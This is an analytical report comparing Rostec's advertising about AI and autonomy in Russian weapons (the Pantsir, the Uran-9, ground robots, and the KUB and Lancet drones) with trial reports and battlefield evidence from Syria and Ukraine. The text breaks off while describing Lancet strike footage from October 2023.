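# Rostec's military AI and autonomy claims compared with evidence from Syria and Ukraine

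## What Rostec's companies advertised and how autonomy is judged

Rostec is the state corporation that holds much of Russia's arms industry. Since 2017, companies it wholly or partly owns have advertised weapons as using artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, and have sometimes claimed that the weapons can attack without an operator. The products include a gun turret, ground robots (uncrewed vehicles, armed or unarmed) and loitering munitions, which are drones with a built-in warhead that can circle over an area before diving on a target. Russia deployed some of these products in the wars in Syria and Ukraine, and independent analysts have since compared the advertising with trial reports, strike footage, wreckage and operators' accounts.

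That comparison depends on knowing which weapons are Rostec's and what a weapon must do to count as autonomous. Press coverage often blurs both.

### Which weapons are Rostec's

Ukraine's military intelligence service keeps a public register of Russian arms makers to support sanctions. By February 2026 it had listed nearly 500 Rostec companies, according to ArmyInform's *DIU publishes data on 39 enterprises belonging to the Russian Kalashnikov Concern* (2026). Rostec groups its companies into holdings, one of which includes the Shipunov Instrument Design Bureau (KBP), according to Rostec's *High Precision Weapons* (2024). KBP makes the Pantsir, a short-range air-defence system that combines missiles with 30-millimetre cannon, so the Pantsir is clearly a Rostec product.

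Rostec also owns the arms exporter Rosoboronexport, whose *Company history* names Rostec as sole shareholder. Rosoboronexport is the only state intermediary for Russia's foreign arms trade and handles all types of military goods, whoever makes them. A drone on its trade fair stand may therefore come from a firm in which Rostec has a small stake or none.

Kalashnikov, the rifle maker, is a harder case, and it matters because its affiliate ZALA Aero builds the KUB and Lancet loitering munitions. Rostec held a majority of Kalashnikov until February 2018, when it sold 26% of the shares to Kalashnikov's director, Alexei Krivoruchko, and his company. It kept a blocking stake of 25% plus one share, according to its announcement, *Interest of Private Investors in Kalashnikov's Capital Increased to 75%* (2018). Sergey Chemezov, Rostec's head, said at the time that Rostec kept the right to influence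 key processes at Kalashnikov. In November 2020 Reuters reported that Krivoruchko, by then a deputy defence minister, had transferred the private stake of 75% minus one share to Alan Lushnikov, a former deputy transport minister. Rostec's stake was unchanged, and the British government's sanctions listing, as reproduced in the OpenSanctions database, also gives it as 25% plus one share.

Kalashnikov in turn owns only part of ZALA, a stake Rostec put at 51% in 2018. The register entry *JOINT STOCK COMPANY CONCERN KALASHNIKOV*, by Ukraine's Defence Intelligence, now lists Kalashnikov as holding 49% of CST LLC, the ZALA group company that makes the Lancet and the KUB. The two figures may refer to different legal entities, so the difference does not prove that Kalashnikov sold any shares. Rostec's quarter share of Kalashnikov gives it an indirect interest of about 12% in CST LLC. Ukraine's security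 service, the SSU, calls the designer Aleksandr Zakharov ZALA's owner. ZALA is a Rostec company in the sense that Rostec owns part of it through Kalashnikov and can block major decisions at Kalashnikov. The Ukrainian register describes Kalashnikov simply as a Rostec holding, which makes the tie sound closer than a quarter share would suggest.

Several other Russian systems come up in the same debates but should not be credited to Rostec without evidence. They are the Orion drone, made by Kronshtadt; the Marker ground robot, from the Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's counterpart to the American defence research agency DARPA; and the Molniya and V2U drones.

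### From remote control to an autonomous weapon

In a hypothetical strike, a small drone with a warhead flies over a road behind the front, where there is a tank, a supply truck and a farmer's tractor, and hits the tank. Human and machine could have divided the work of that strike in four different ways.

Under remote control, a pilot in a dugout watches the drone's video, picks out the tank and steers until impact, making every decision. The attack depends on the radio link, so electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving radio links and satellite navigation) can end it at any time. An observer would expect to detect control signals up to the last moment and to see the drone drift or crash when a jammer comes on. Surviving a jammer is weak evidence of autonomy by itself, because the Russian and Ukrainian armies both now fly drones that a human steers through fibre-optic cable, which jamming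 does not affect.

With target lock, the pilot marks a tank on the screen and software steers the drone towards it for the last stretch of the flight, even if the radio link drops. The pilot has already chosen the target and decided to attack. In recorded video, target lock appears as a frame that settles on one object after the pilot selects it and follows it as it moves. Gregory Allen, then director of the AI governance project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out in the 2022 CSIS commentary *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* that heat-seeking missiles such as the Javelin and Stinger have worked on this principle for decades.

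Target recognition starts before the pilot has chosen a target. Software uses its training to label the objects in the camera image, such as "tank" or "truck", and may mislabel a tractor as a truck. The pilot then decides which object to attack, if any. The evidence for target recognition is labels on several objects at once in the operator's video, or a capable processor in the wreckage with a stored model trained on vehicles. Allen explains that such a system is hard to build because a neural network needs many training images that closely resemble what it will see in use, and these are harder to get from an enemy's army than from a commercial customer. The war has eased that problem for Russia because its drones can film Western equipment in Ukraine.

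In the last version, the crew only launches the drone towards a stretch of road. The software finds the three vehicles, picks the tank and dives. This drone is an autonomous weapon under US Department of Defense policy because, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Allen applies the same standard to Russian weapons. A mission file, an on-board log or the crew's testimony would settle whether a drone met it, by showing what instructions the crew gave before launch and whether anyone sent a command afterwards. Film of the hit would not be enough, because a locked-on drone and an autonomous one look much the same in the final seconds.

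A drone can fly without a radio link towards a target that a human picked earlier, so a missing link also does not settle whether it is autonomous. Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, recalls the dispute over Kargu-2 loitering munitions in Libya in her early 2023 article on Russian claims for the Network for Strategic Analysis. A 2021 United Nations report described the munitions as attacking without needing a data connection to the operator, but experts disagreed about what that implied.

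The sequence also shows that AI and autonomy are separate properties. A drone with excellent target recognition is not an autonomous weapon if a human chooses its targets. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, circles in search of radar emissions and attacks their source without modern AI. A buyer therefore can't tell from an advertisement's mention of AI whether a human or the weapon picks the target.

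### Four claims and what stands behind them

A fielded capability is a function that someone has shown to work in combat. A trade-fair display or a test does not meet that standard. These claims are in date order.

- July 2017: a gun turret run by a neural network. Kalashnikov's spokeswoman told the state news agency that the firm had developed a "fully automated combat module" able to identify targets and make decisions, as reported in TASS's *Kalashnikov gunmaker develops combat module based on artificial intelligence* (2017). Rostec still owned most of Kalashnikov. That August Krivoruchko said the firm could not show everything openly but that the technology worked, and he hoped for serial production the following year, according to DefenseMirror's *Kalashnikov To Begin Production Of Combat Module Using Neural Network Technologies* (2017). The firm did show hardware: the defence minister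 visited its pavilion at the Army-2017 fair, where the module was on display, and a year later Army Recognition photographed it on a ground robot called Soratnik. By then Kalashnikov described two modes, one in which the turret recognises and tracks targets for a remote operator and one in which it works alone. The first is target recognition and quite believable. For the second there is only the company's word, and in 2022 Allen still wrote of the module as something Kalashnikov had talked about seeking to develop.

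- About 2020: Pantsir software that chooses tactics. The newspaper Izvestia reported that the system could detect, classify and fire at aircraft without an operator, rank them by danger and select the best tactics against a raid. The Strategist's *What’s happened to Russia’s much-vaunted battlefield AI?*, a 2022 article from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, quotes the report and advises wariness about Russian claims of full autonomy. The Pantsir itself is certainly in service, and Rostec announced another delivery in August 2026. The tactical software is another matter. When Rostec praised the system's combat record in a delivery notice (Rostec, 2025), it credited the crews with detecting and destroying targets. Morris (2024), in *Army-2024*, describes KBP's newer Pantsir-SMD-E as a system that one operator runs by fibre-optic cable from a shelter. Neither text rules out an automatic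 mode. They do show people at the controls.

- June 2026: a drone that evades interceptors. Rostec presented the Supercam S180, a reconnaissance drone, at a security fair in Belarus and compared it to the hero of *The Matrix* dodging bullets. The details in Sputnik Serbia's *„Ростех“ направио беспилотну летелицу инспирисану „Матриксом* (2026) are more modest. A rear camera with AI spots an approaching drone, a radio detector listens for its signals, and the aircraft warns its operator, who carries out the evasive manoeuvre. That is recognition for self-protection on an unarmed aircraft. Sputnik Serbia's headline credits Rostec with making the drone. The article reports no trial, and everything in it about the function comes from Rostec's announcement.

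- October 2026: AI strike drones close to cruise missiles. Rostec said it would present new models in 2027 with longer range, higher speed and "elements" of AI, as CNews' *Россия готовит к производству БПЛА с характеристиками крылатых ракет* (2026) reports. The one named product is the Dan-T, with a reported range of about 500 kilometres and a warhead of about 135 kilograms. It exists at least as an exhibit: according to Sputnik's *Russia to Unveil New AI-Powered Drones With Cruise Missile Capabilities* (2026), it made its debut at an air show in Egypt that year. What the AI would do is anyone's guess. It could correct navigation, recognise a building or choose among targets, and Rostec's spokesperson did not say which. For the 2027 models there is nothing beyond the announcement.

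### Why the claims are vague, and why checking them became harder

Nadibaidze argues that this vagueness is useful to Russian officials. At home, "AI" supports Russia's image as a great power with the most modern weapons. In May 2021 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, claimed serial production of robots able to fight on their own, and Vladimir Putin has often said that Russia has weapons without equal abroad. Officials can also invoke AI to present Russia's strikes as careful and lawful, because people associate it with precision. Shoigu said in April 2022 that AI elements had made the targeting of Kalibr cruise missiles more efficient. In July 2022, Kalibr missiles killed more than 20 civilians in Vinnytsia.

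Her argument explains why officials would make such claims whether or not they were true, but it cannot show that any given claim is false. Rostec also has a simpler motive, which is to sell weapons. Mandal (2026) reports in *DSA 2026* that a Rosoboronexport representative was promoting an upgraded export version of the Lancet in Kuala Lumpur in April 2026.

Some of the confusion is also unintentional. Katarzyna Zysk, a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, attributes confusion about what AI is to the varying degrees of autonomy and intelligence that systems can have. Zysk explains in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (2023) that Russian writers distinguish "automation", which covers remotely controlled and semi-autonomous weapons, from "intellectualization", which adds machine learning. Russia has built automated weapons since Soviet times and is much further along with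 them than with weapons that use machine learning. A Pantsir that fires without an operator could be purely automated, even if newspapers call it intelligent.

Samuel Bendett of CNA, an American research organisation, has followed Russian military journals, official statements and the trade press longer than most. He and his CNA colleagues contributed to *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), a survey for the Pentagon's AI centre. Its military chapters relied heavily on open Russian news reports, and the team warned that many people who speak and write about AI do not understand it. So even the best outside work before the invasion drew on some of the same channels that carried the advertising. It could establish what Russians said they were building more reliably than what worked.

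In *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (Center for a New American Security, 2024), Bendett noted that public data had shrunk since the invasion, and he found it hard to tell whether the Russian military had used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine at all. In late 2025 he told Jacobsen, in *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War*, that Russian papers on military AI had become generally superficial, and that one might spend three quarters of its length summarising Western programmes. He had also heard nothing more of the military AI centre that the defence ministry announced in 2022. He now has to assume that Russia is pursuing what Ukraine is pursuing, which is reasonable but is inferred from Ukraine's behaviour.

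Silence about a capability is therefore weaker evidence of its absence than it was in 2022. Allen's doubts that year rested partly on Kalashnikov's habit of boasting. If one of its drones had gained autonomous targeting, he reasoned, the company would surely have advertised it. That was a fair inference about a firm courting foreign buyers in the first months of the war. But Russia does not publicly acknowledge the V2U, and Bendett says that what is known of it comes mainly from Ukrainian sources, who have the wreckage but are also a party to the war.

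## The Uran-9 trial in Syria and Russia's ground robots since

The most detailed public evidence about any Russian combat robot concerns the Uran-9, a tracked vehicle the size of a small tank that the Russian military tested in Syria. In April 2018 a researcher from a Defence Ministry institute told a conference what had gone wrong in the trial. Rostec had helped sell the robot, so his findings allow a rare direct comparison between Rostec's advertising and a user's experience.

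### Who sold the Uran-9 and who made it

On 30 December 2015 Rosoboronexport, Rostec's arms exporter, announced that it would offer the Uran-9 to foreign buyers from 2016, according to Shephard Media's *Uran-9 set for release*. Each set consisted of two robots, a tractor to transport them and a mobile control post. Each robot carried a 30-millimetre automatic cannon, a machine gun and Ataka anti-tank missiles. Rosoboronexport promised remote reconnaissance and fire support, and listed "target detection, identification and tracking equipment", according to the announcement in DefenceTalk's *Russia to market armed unmanned armored vehicle*. That phrase could mean target recognition software or only a good camera used by a human operator, and the control post suggests the latter. Rostec was still promoting its "famous" robot in September 2016, as a press release in Army Recognition's *Army 2016*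 (2016) shows.

A firm called 766 UPTK developed the Uran-9, and sources disagree about who owned it. Janes (2019) described it as a subsidiary of Rostec's Kalashnikov group. *Russian Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs) in the War Against Ukraine* (2026), by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, lists it as the Defence Ministry's Special Design Bureau, its name since 2023. The firm may have changed hands, or one of the sources may be mistaken. Even if Janes was right, Rostec held only a quarter of Kalashnikov by 2019. So Rostec certainly sold the Uran-9 but may have had little part in building it.

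### What Anisimov reported

Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* describes a talk by Andrei Anisimov, a senior research officer at the ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, at a conference held on 3–6 April 2018 at a naval academy in St Petersburg. He said that among low-rise buildings, operators could reliably control the Uran-9 from only 300 to 500 metres away on average. He also said they lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

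*Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) notes that the designers had intended a range of up to 3 kilometres, or 6 for a team of robots. The robot therefore lost between 83% and 90% of its advertised range. News reports have presented these numbers slightly differently. Task & Purpose gave the intended range as 2,800 metres, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) reports that the interruptions lasted anywhere from a minute to an hour and a half, which makes the 17 short ones sound much worse than they were.

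StateWatch points out that the 3 kilometres assume a clear line of sight, so Anisimov's figure does not show that the robot would have failed to reach that range across an open field. But according to Army Technology's *Uran-9*, the robot's makers designed it for units fighting in urban environments, where a range that holds only in the open is not much use.

The cannon also fired late six times and failed outright once, and Anisimov counted eight faults in the launch circuits of the anti-tank missiles. Neither the weapons nor the sights were stabilised, so the robot had to stop to shoot. Its cameras could detect and identify targets at no more than 2 kilometres, the thermal channel of the sight failed twice, and the operators worked from monochrome, low-resolution screens. A separate device for spotting enemy optics did not detect them adequately and produced a lot of interference. The rollers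 and suspension springs in the running gear were also unreliable.

By Bendett's account, Anisimov expected that uncrewed ground systems in general would be unable to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years. Until then, he favoured using them once, preferably from a fixed position, against fortified targets, with repair crews close by and other troops alongside.

Anisimov's talk is strong evidence. He worked for the robot's intended user, which had invested in the programme and had no obvious reason to embarrass it in public, and he gave counts of specific faults. However, a customer can gain from criticising a supplier, so the source is not perfectly disinterested. Bendett read the talk as a possible sign of the ministry's attitude to its manufacturers, and added the words "if true". The published accounts also give the number of failures without the hours or missions over which they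 occurred, so nobody can calculate a failure rate.

The Syrian trial provides little evidence about AI because it tested a remotely controlled vehicle, and most of the failures were in the radio, springs and gun mechanisms. Anisimov named low autonomy and difficulty telling friend from foe as general problems with such robots, and he thought every country developing them had the same problems. But he reported no test of software that recognises or chooses targets. The trial refutes the claim that the Uran-9 was ready for urban combat, but it does not show how well any Russian targeting software worked in 2018.

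### Redesign and adoption

Russia kept trying to sell the Uran-9 abroad. In 2019 its military export agency said foreign customers had asked for the export version, the Uran-9E, according to Fediushko's *Russia to export armed ground robots*. Kohanets writes in *From Hype to Humiliation* that Myanmar's generals watched demonstrations over several years, but no public contract followed.

The ministry said that the Uran-9 had undergone the necessary changes after Syria, but StateWatch judges that these only partly solved its control and movement problems. Sources disagree on when the army adopted it. Kohanets gives 2019, but Cranny-Evans (2021) reported that in October 2021 General Oleg Salyukov, head of the ground forces, was still speaking of accepting the robot during 2022 and of large-scale tests to decide how many to buy. Those plans suggest that the army had not yet settled whether the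 robot worked, whatever its formal status.

Bendett writes in *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* that the redesigned robot appeared in the Zapad-2021 exercise, where it "apparently" destroyed enemy units 3 to 5 kilometres away. If so, either its optics had improved a great deal since Syria or someone else was finding its targets. We can't tell which, because the exercise was scripted. There is no comparable report by the ministry's researchers on the redesigned version to balance the official account.

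### How Bendett's assessment developed

In his 2018 evaluation, Bendett acknowledged that weapons often fail in their first field trials and that Russia had sent some 200 types to Syria partly to find their faults. Still, he thought that so many failures at once pointed to deeper problems with Russian combat robots. He also suggested that many observers had assumed the Uran-9 would perform as built, though there were already hints to the contrary in a video the ministry had released earlier. The video showed the vehicle on a large open field with few obstacles, firing its machine guns on the move but its cannon only when stationary.

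By 2021 the claims had shifted towards autonomy, and people routinely described the Uran-9 as able to drive itself to a target designated by a human and destroy it. In Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia’s Robot Army*, Bendett answered that all public data on its testing "still shows a human operator directing the vehicle". He said that all Russian ground robots and drones operated under constant human supervision. He was relying on public material, which might not cover secret tests. Even the description he disputed had a human choosing the target, so it did not describe an autonomous weapon.

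Russia's uncrewed systems did little in the first weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, and critics asked whether the publicity had misled specialists. Bendett (2022) partly agreed in *To Robot or Not to Robot?*, writing that the Russian public sources analysts had relied on gave few technical details and made some hyperbolic promises. The exercises that Russian media described were also poor tests, because the opposing side rarely used countermeasures and the drones always won. Few of the ministry's dozens of projects had reached serious testing, and most ground robots had not progressed beyond that stage.

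He did not accept that analysts had been wrong overall. In his view, the bigger mistake was the early verdict that they had overrated Russian drones. The following months overturned that verdict, as reconnaissance drones became central to how Russia fought. Analysts had also correctly understood Russia's commitment to robotics.

That defence works better for aircraft than for ground robots. The Uran-9 had raised the question of whether the technology works, which is much harder to establish than whether an army is committed to it. Bendett's essay, published on 30 June 2022, referred to a growing use of ground systems in Ukraine. A few days later, in *Russian Military Autonomy in Ukraine*, Bendett and Edmonds (2022) reported finding only several instances of their use on social media, all involving a single type of mine-clearing robot, in videos that looked carefully orchestrated.

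### Uran-6 and Marker in Ukraine

That robot was the Uran-6, a remotely controlled machine from the same developer as the Uran-9. It is based on a Croatian design and had already cleared mines in Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. An operator has to stand nearby, which is dangerous under fire, and Bendett and Edmonds thought this was probably why so little footage existed. The Russian military sent it in only after clearing the area of ground and air threats, and still lost one in Mariupol, according to Ukrainska Pravda. The Uran-6 is a working mine-clearing robot already in the field, but it is unarmed and not autonomous.

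Marker, which the Advanced Research Foundation developed with the robotics firm Android Technologies, came with much bigger promises. In February 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the Russian space agency who had taken up the cause of military volunteers, announced that several Markers had reached the Donbas. He said his team would load combat algorithms and images of targets into them and fit them with anti-tank weapons. The presumed opponents were Western tanks such as the Abrams and Leopard.

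Marker did have some real autonomy. In 2021, several of the vehicles drove themselves through forest to a destination their developers had chosen beforehand. However, navigating a forest is a different problem from telling a Leopard from a Russian tank under fire. Bendett noted in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that little was known about the quality of Rogozin's target data, or about whether an operator would make the final decision to fire. He suspected that self-promotion was part of the reason for the deployment.

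More than a year later, Bendett found no sign in Russian state media or on pro-Russian Telegram channels that the combat test had taken place. Those channels had eagerly advertised the robots' arrival, so their silence is some evidence that it did not. According to StateWatch, Rogozin himself wrote in December 2024 that the military customer had lost interest at the demonstration stage. Nobody has shown that Marker recognised, let alone attacked, a Ukrainian tank.

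The Uran-9 never appeared in Ukraine. Bendett says the heavier pre-war robots were absent because Russia had developed them in tiny numbers and on safe ranges, with the operator close by and no worked-out plan for losing or recovering them. By 2024, pilots could use small explosive drones with live video feeds to hunt down almost any vehicle within 10 to 15 kilometres of the front, so a big, expensive robot would not have lasted long.

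### The robots that replaced them

Russian soldiers and volunteers turned to cheap machines instead. The most common is the Kuryer, a small tracked platform that began as a volunteer project. Bendett puts its basic cost at around 1 million roubles (about $11,000), compared with a reported 6 million for the older Platforma-M. In spring 2024 a Russian soldier described how several Kuryers had surprised Ukrainian troops with machine-gun fire. Footage from late March, possibly of the same attack, shows Ukrainian drones destroying several of them. Anisimov's estimate of 10 to 15 years was therefore too pessimistic for small armed robots, but his idea of using them as expendable machines against fortified positions held up rather well.

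By April 2026 StateWatch had identified 32 Russian ground robot models and found at least 20 of them in combat use, in Ukraine or in Russia's Kursk region. Levytska's (2026) summary, *Russia uses at least 20 types of ground robotic systems in war*, reports that all the machines at the front remained remotely controlled. StateWatch worked mainly from Russian media, social networks and company registers, so it could have missed a discreet trial. But it was arguing for wider sanctions, so it had a strong incentive to emphasize any autonomous weapon it found.

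Russia's ground robots are growing in number. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said the troops received several hundred in 2024 and would get roughly ten times as many in 2025. Their contribution to logistics is still small, at about 0.2% according to StateWatch. The exact percentage is unreliable, since StateWatch takes it from European Security & Defence's *The Emerging Role of UGVs* (2026), which also notes that Russian officials disclose no precise production figures.

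Internal Russian military documents obtained by Ukrainska Pravda put a robot's average travel at 3 kilometres a week, which also suggests short trips in the rear. The Insider's *Robots in arms* reports that observers counting losses from photographs and video had recorded 71 Russian ground robots knocked out by April 2026, against 207 Ukrainian ones. Russia's lower losses probably reflect less use, because robots sent to the front tend to be destroyed.

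The main obstacle has been unreliable control links, a problem Anisimov would have recognised. Russian units had been steering many of their robots through Starlink terminals, and most lost access in February 2026. They went back to radio, which hills and Ukrainian electronic warfare interrupt, and tried relays, escort drones and fibre-optic cable. In a few cases the operator climbed aboard and drove. The Insider reports that Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone developer, admitted that use had declined and blamed both the broken links and commanders' fear of losing costly equipment.

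Rostec had a part in only six of the 32 models. Four come from the Rostec holding that includes KBP, the maker of the Pantsir, and the other two have a Rostec company among their developers.

| Robot | Developer | Main job | Use in the war, per StateWatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depesha | KBP | Supply, evacuation, mine-laying | Recorded in combat |
| Prokhod-1 | Signal institute | Heavy mine clearing | Used in Ukraine |
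| MGR-4 Shmel | Same holding | Clearing anti-personnel mines | Used in occupied territory |
| Karakal | Kurgan Machine-Building Plant | Supply, evacuation | Unknown |
| Soratnik | Defence Ministry bureau and Kalashnikov | Fire support | None reported |
| Nerekhta | Degtyarev Plant and Signal institute | Fire support, reconnaissance | None recorded |

The Rostec robots known to be in use carry loads or deal with mines, although the Depesha can also take a weapon. There is no record of the two designed mainly to fight being used in the war. None of the six is known to have selected and attacked a target by itself in combat. Private firms outside Rostec make the models that reach the front in the largest numbers, such as the Kuryer and the Varan.

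Russia's ground robots are gaining some automation. The Impuls-M, made by a private company that cooperates with Rostec, can drive back to base when it loses its link, a useful function that doesn't involve choosing targets. According to StateWatch, Rostec funds an engineering school at Tula State University that is working with the KBP holding on a family of autonomous robots using AI. That project is still in development, and there is no trial report like Anisimov's to judge it by.

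## KUB and Lancet in company texts and strike footage

Russia's ground robots have done little fighting, but the KUB and the Lancet, two loitering munitions built by ZALA Aero, have both seen combat in Ukraine. The Lancet's many hits on vehicles there show that it is an effective weapon, but not that it chooses its own targets, although people often treat its success as proof of the advertising. Outsiders first tried to determine whether either drone had ever chosen its own target by studying company texts and recorded video.

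### What the makers claimed

Kalashnikov presented the KUB at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in February 2019. Rostec's *Kalashnikov Concern Created KYB-UAV, a New High-Precision Unmanned Attack Complex* (2019) describes a small drone that can carry a 3-kilogram payload and fly for 30 minutes at up to 130 kilometres per hour. Its crew can either enter coordinates or send it to "the image from the guidance target load". Kalashnikov's own English version, in Defence Blog's *Kalashnikov promotes its 'suicide drone' in the MENA region* (2019), says the coordinates are "specified manually or acquired from payload targeting image", where "payload" presumably means the camera. Rostec called the KUB an "intellectual" weapon but did not mention AI. It also said the drone had passed its tests and was ready for use, but TASS's *Kamikaze drones successfully used in Russia's special operation in Ukraine* dates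 its successful state trials to November 2021.

Kalashnikov claimed much more for the Lancet, which it unveiled that June. The company called it a smart weapon "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target", according to Russian Aviation's *Kalashnikov presented precision UAV weapon system ZALA LANCET* (2019). It had a range of 40 kilometres, could aim using coordinates, optical sensors or both, and carried a video link for confirming hits. In June 2022 Rostec told TASS that the Lancet was "highly autonomous", with an optical system that "helps independently ferret out and destroy a target". Taken literally, Kalashnikov's sentence describes an autonomous weapon, but Rostec's is vaguer because a system that "helps" may leave the choice of target to an operator.

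In February 2021 Rostec announced that the KUB and Lancet had been tested in Syria and that the Russian military would get priority in buying them, according to Chatham House. Azerbaijan had just used such weapons effectively in Nagorno-Karabakh, and the Defence Ministry had asked industry to hurry. Some evidence supports the announcement. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian UAV Technology and Loitering Munitions* reports that the ministry released video that April of special forces using a Lancet against moving and stationary targets in Syria. Israeli sources later confirmed that an upgraded Lancet-3 was in Syria after noticing its larger warhead, according to Shephard's *Syria functions as combat lab for redesigned Lancet-3 loitering munition*. The KUB seems to have done less well. The National Interest's *Drones Hunting Drones* cites an article saying that the KUB's electronics and control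 station still needed work after a combat test in 2019.

The Syrian tests probably took place, but Rostec published nothing about them as detailed as Anisimov's talk on the Uran-9, and they are not evidence of autonomy. During this period, ZALA's designer, Aleksandr Zakharov, also promoted "air mining", in which Lancets circle while waiting for enemy drones and then dive on them. According to Army Recognition, he said that a Lancet could do this for several hours, but Chatham House gives its endurance as 40 minutes.

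### The WIRED story and Allen's reply

In March 2022, photographs of crashed KUBs in Ukraine appeared on social media. WIRED's *Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare* (2022) linked the drone to ZALA's claim of "intelligent detection and recognition of objects by class and type in real time", but said it was unclear whether the drone had worked that way in Ukraine. In his CSIS commentary, Gregory Allen complained that other outlets had dropped this caveat and argued that ZALA's claim was not about the KUB.

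The phrase comes from a 2019 press release about AIVI, ZALA's image-recognition system for drones. Allen pointed out that the release never mentioned the KUB or any military use, and that ZALA was selling the system to industry and agriculture. He was right about the KUB but slightly overstated the absence of military uses. In the English text that UAS Vision (2019) reproduces, ZALA's list of uses begins with "aerial reconnaissance", ahead of rescue work, forest fires and illegal dumps. Air Recognition's *Zala Aero develops world's first artificial intelligence identification system* (2019) carries a TASS report in which the firm also named air reconnaissance. CNA's Bendett and Edmonds cite the Russian release for the claim that AI is part of the maker's civilian and military drones. Still, AIVI combines several cameras into a panoramic view to save a human operator work. That would be an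 odd feature for a drone that destroys itself within half an hour of launch, and ZALA did not suggest that it had put AIVI in one.

Allen then discussed the "payload targeting image", which some people took to mean that the KUB compares incoming images with a stored picture. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots*, attributed to ZALA the claim that the operator uploads a picture of a target before launch and the drone then finds similar targets by itself. Zachary Kallenborn, who researches drone warfare, took a similar claim from the Dutch organisation Pax, which had taken it from Jane's International Defence Review. On that basis, he wrote in *Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?* (2022) that analysts appeared to have spotted a killer robot. Allen did not discuss this chain of sources.

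Allen interprets the image as the live picture from the drone's camera. On this reading, a human picks the target in the picture, and the drone only keeps its lock and flies there. He noted that a Rostec executive had called the KUB a domestic analogue of Israel's Orbiter 1K, whose operators choose targets from the video feed. The analogy is not conclusive, because early press coverage said the Orbiter 1K could also find and destroy targets independently. The announcement's wording supports him better. Rostec wrote of an image *from* the payload, which fits a camera feed but hardly fits a picture loaded beforehand. Nadibaidze, in her article for the Network for Strategic Analysis, also found no indication in Russian sources that the KUB selects its own targets.

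The weakest part of Allen's case is his inference that the KUB lacks AI targeting because Kalashnikov didn't mention it. Later advertising partly supports him. According to Janes, Kalashnikov has since claimed an AI-supported seeker for the Kub-10ME, a model with a bigger warhead, so the firm does advertise AI when it thinks a product has it. But in an announcement for a Saudi arms fair, Rostec (2026) advertised AI target detection and "fully autonomous employment" for another weapon, the RUS-PE, and made no such claim for the Lancet-E, even though the Lancet's makers had been calling it autonomous since 2019. The absence of a claim is therefore weak evidence about what a weapon can do.

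The shortage of training images was probably less of an obstacle than Allen implied, because Ukraine in early 2022 fought mostly with Soviet-designed vehicles, and Russia had plenty of those to photograph. But a neural network trained on them would have struggled to tell a Ukrainian T-72 from a Russian one, which is a good reason not to let it choose targets. Allen quoted an unnamed Russian military source who told RIA Novosti that drones would receive a digital catalogue of NATO equipment. The source was describing a plan for target recognition, in which the drones would map enemy positions and send the map to a command post.

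Other specialists also had doubts. Michael Horowitz, then a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told WIRED that the autonomy in such drones often amounts to manoeuvring towards a target that a human has identified. Bendett asked how a drone could make sense of a battlefield that confused Russia's ground forces. Allen's conclusion about the KUB looks right, mostly because nobody had produced positive evidence against it. His arguments make AI targeting unlikely but, as he acknowledged, don't rule out an unannounced upgrade.

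Allen treated the Lancet differently because he accepted that its maker, Kalashnikov, was marketing it as an autonomous weapon that a human could also control remotely. He wrote that Russia had used the Lancet by remote control in Syria and would be tempted to switch on the autonomous mode in Ukraine if it worked as advertised. The Rostec executive compared the Lancet to Israel's Harop. This makes the autonomy claim somewhat less clear, since the Harop's manufacturer says its operator picks the target from the video.

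### What CNA expected and what it found

Three weeks before the invasion, Edmonds and Bendett (2022) predicted in *Russian Military Autonomy in a Ukraine Conflict* that drones would play a large part in any war, mainly by finding targets for artillery and missiles. They expected little from ground robots. The KUB and the Lancet appear only in the table at the end of the paper, among the systems Russia could use, each described as a "tactical loitering munition". Edmonds and Bendett did not repeat the makers' claims about autonomy, so their later scepticism was consistent with their earlier forecast.

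By July, Bendett and Edmonds had four months of war to study. They found evidence of only a limited number of KUB and Lancet strikes, and some signs that the KUB had missed its targets. Several KUBs seem to have crashed without exploding. A bad fuse, jamming or ground fire can cause a dud, so these crashes count against the KUB as a weapon but aren't evidence about its targeting software. The two analysts reported little technological evidence for the AI claims about either drone, and thought that more might emerge as Russia used more of them.

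They also saw no sign of drone swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with each other. The Defence Ministry, not Rostec, had boasted of using one in its Kavkaz-2020 exercise, but the lack of evidence for one in Ukraine still fits the general pattern. Much of their evidence on these drones came from social media posts and Russian news reports, which could have missed a software function.

### The Lancet proves effective

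Over the following year the Lancet became one of the weapons that Ukrainian gunners feared most. Britain's Ministry of Defence judged that it was "highly likely" one of the most effective new capabilities Russia had fielded in the previous 12 months, according to Flying. British intelligence had no reason to promote ZALA's products, so its judgment is stronger evidence than the seller's figures, such as the 4,000 destroyed targets that Rosoboronexport's head claimed in TASS's *Lancet can destroy EW stations developed to suppress it* (2026).

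The ministry also described the Lancet as a drone that someone pilots over enemy territory until a target appears. The Kyiv Independent reports that a longer-range reconnaissance drone, such as the Orlan-10 or the Supercam, finds the target before a crew launches a Lancet from its catapult. A weapon used this way can destroy a lot of artillery without having to search for targets itself.

### "Target acquired"

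The strike footage changed in October 2023. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered "Lancet" drone* describes a strike on a rocket launcher near Toretsk, about 9 kilometres behind the front. The operator first keeps the launcher inside a large square on the screen. A green border then closes around it, the message "target acquired" appears, and the crosshairs stay on the launcher until impact.

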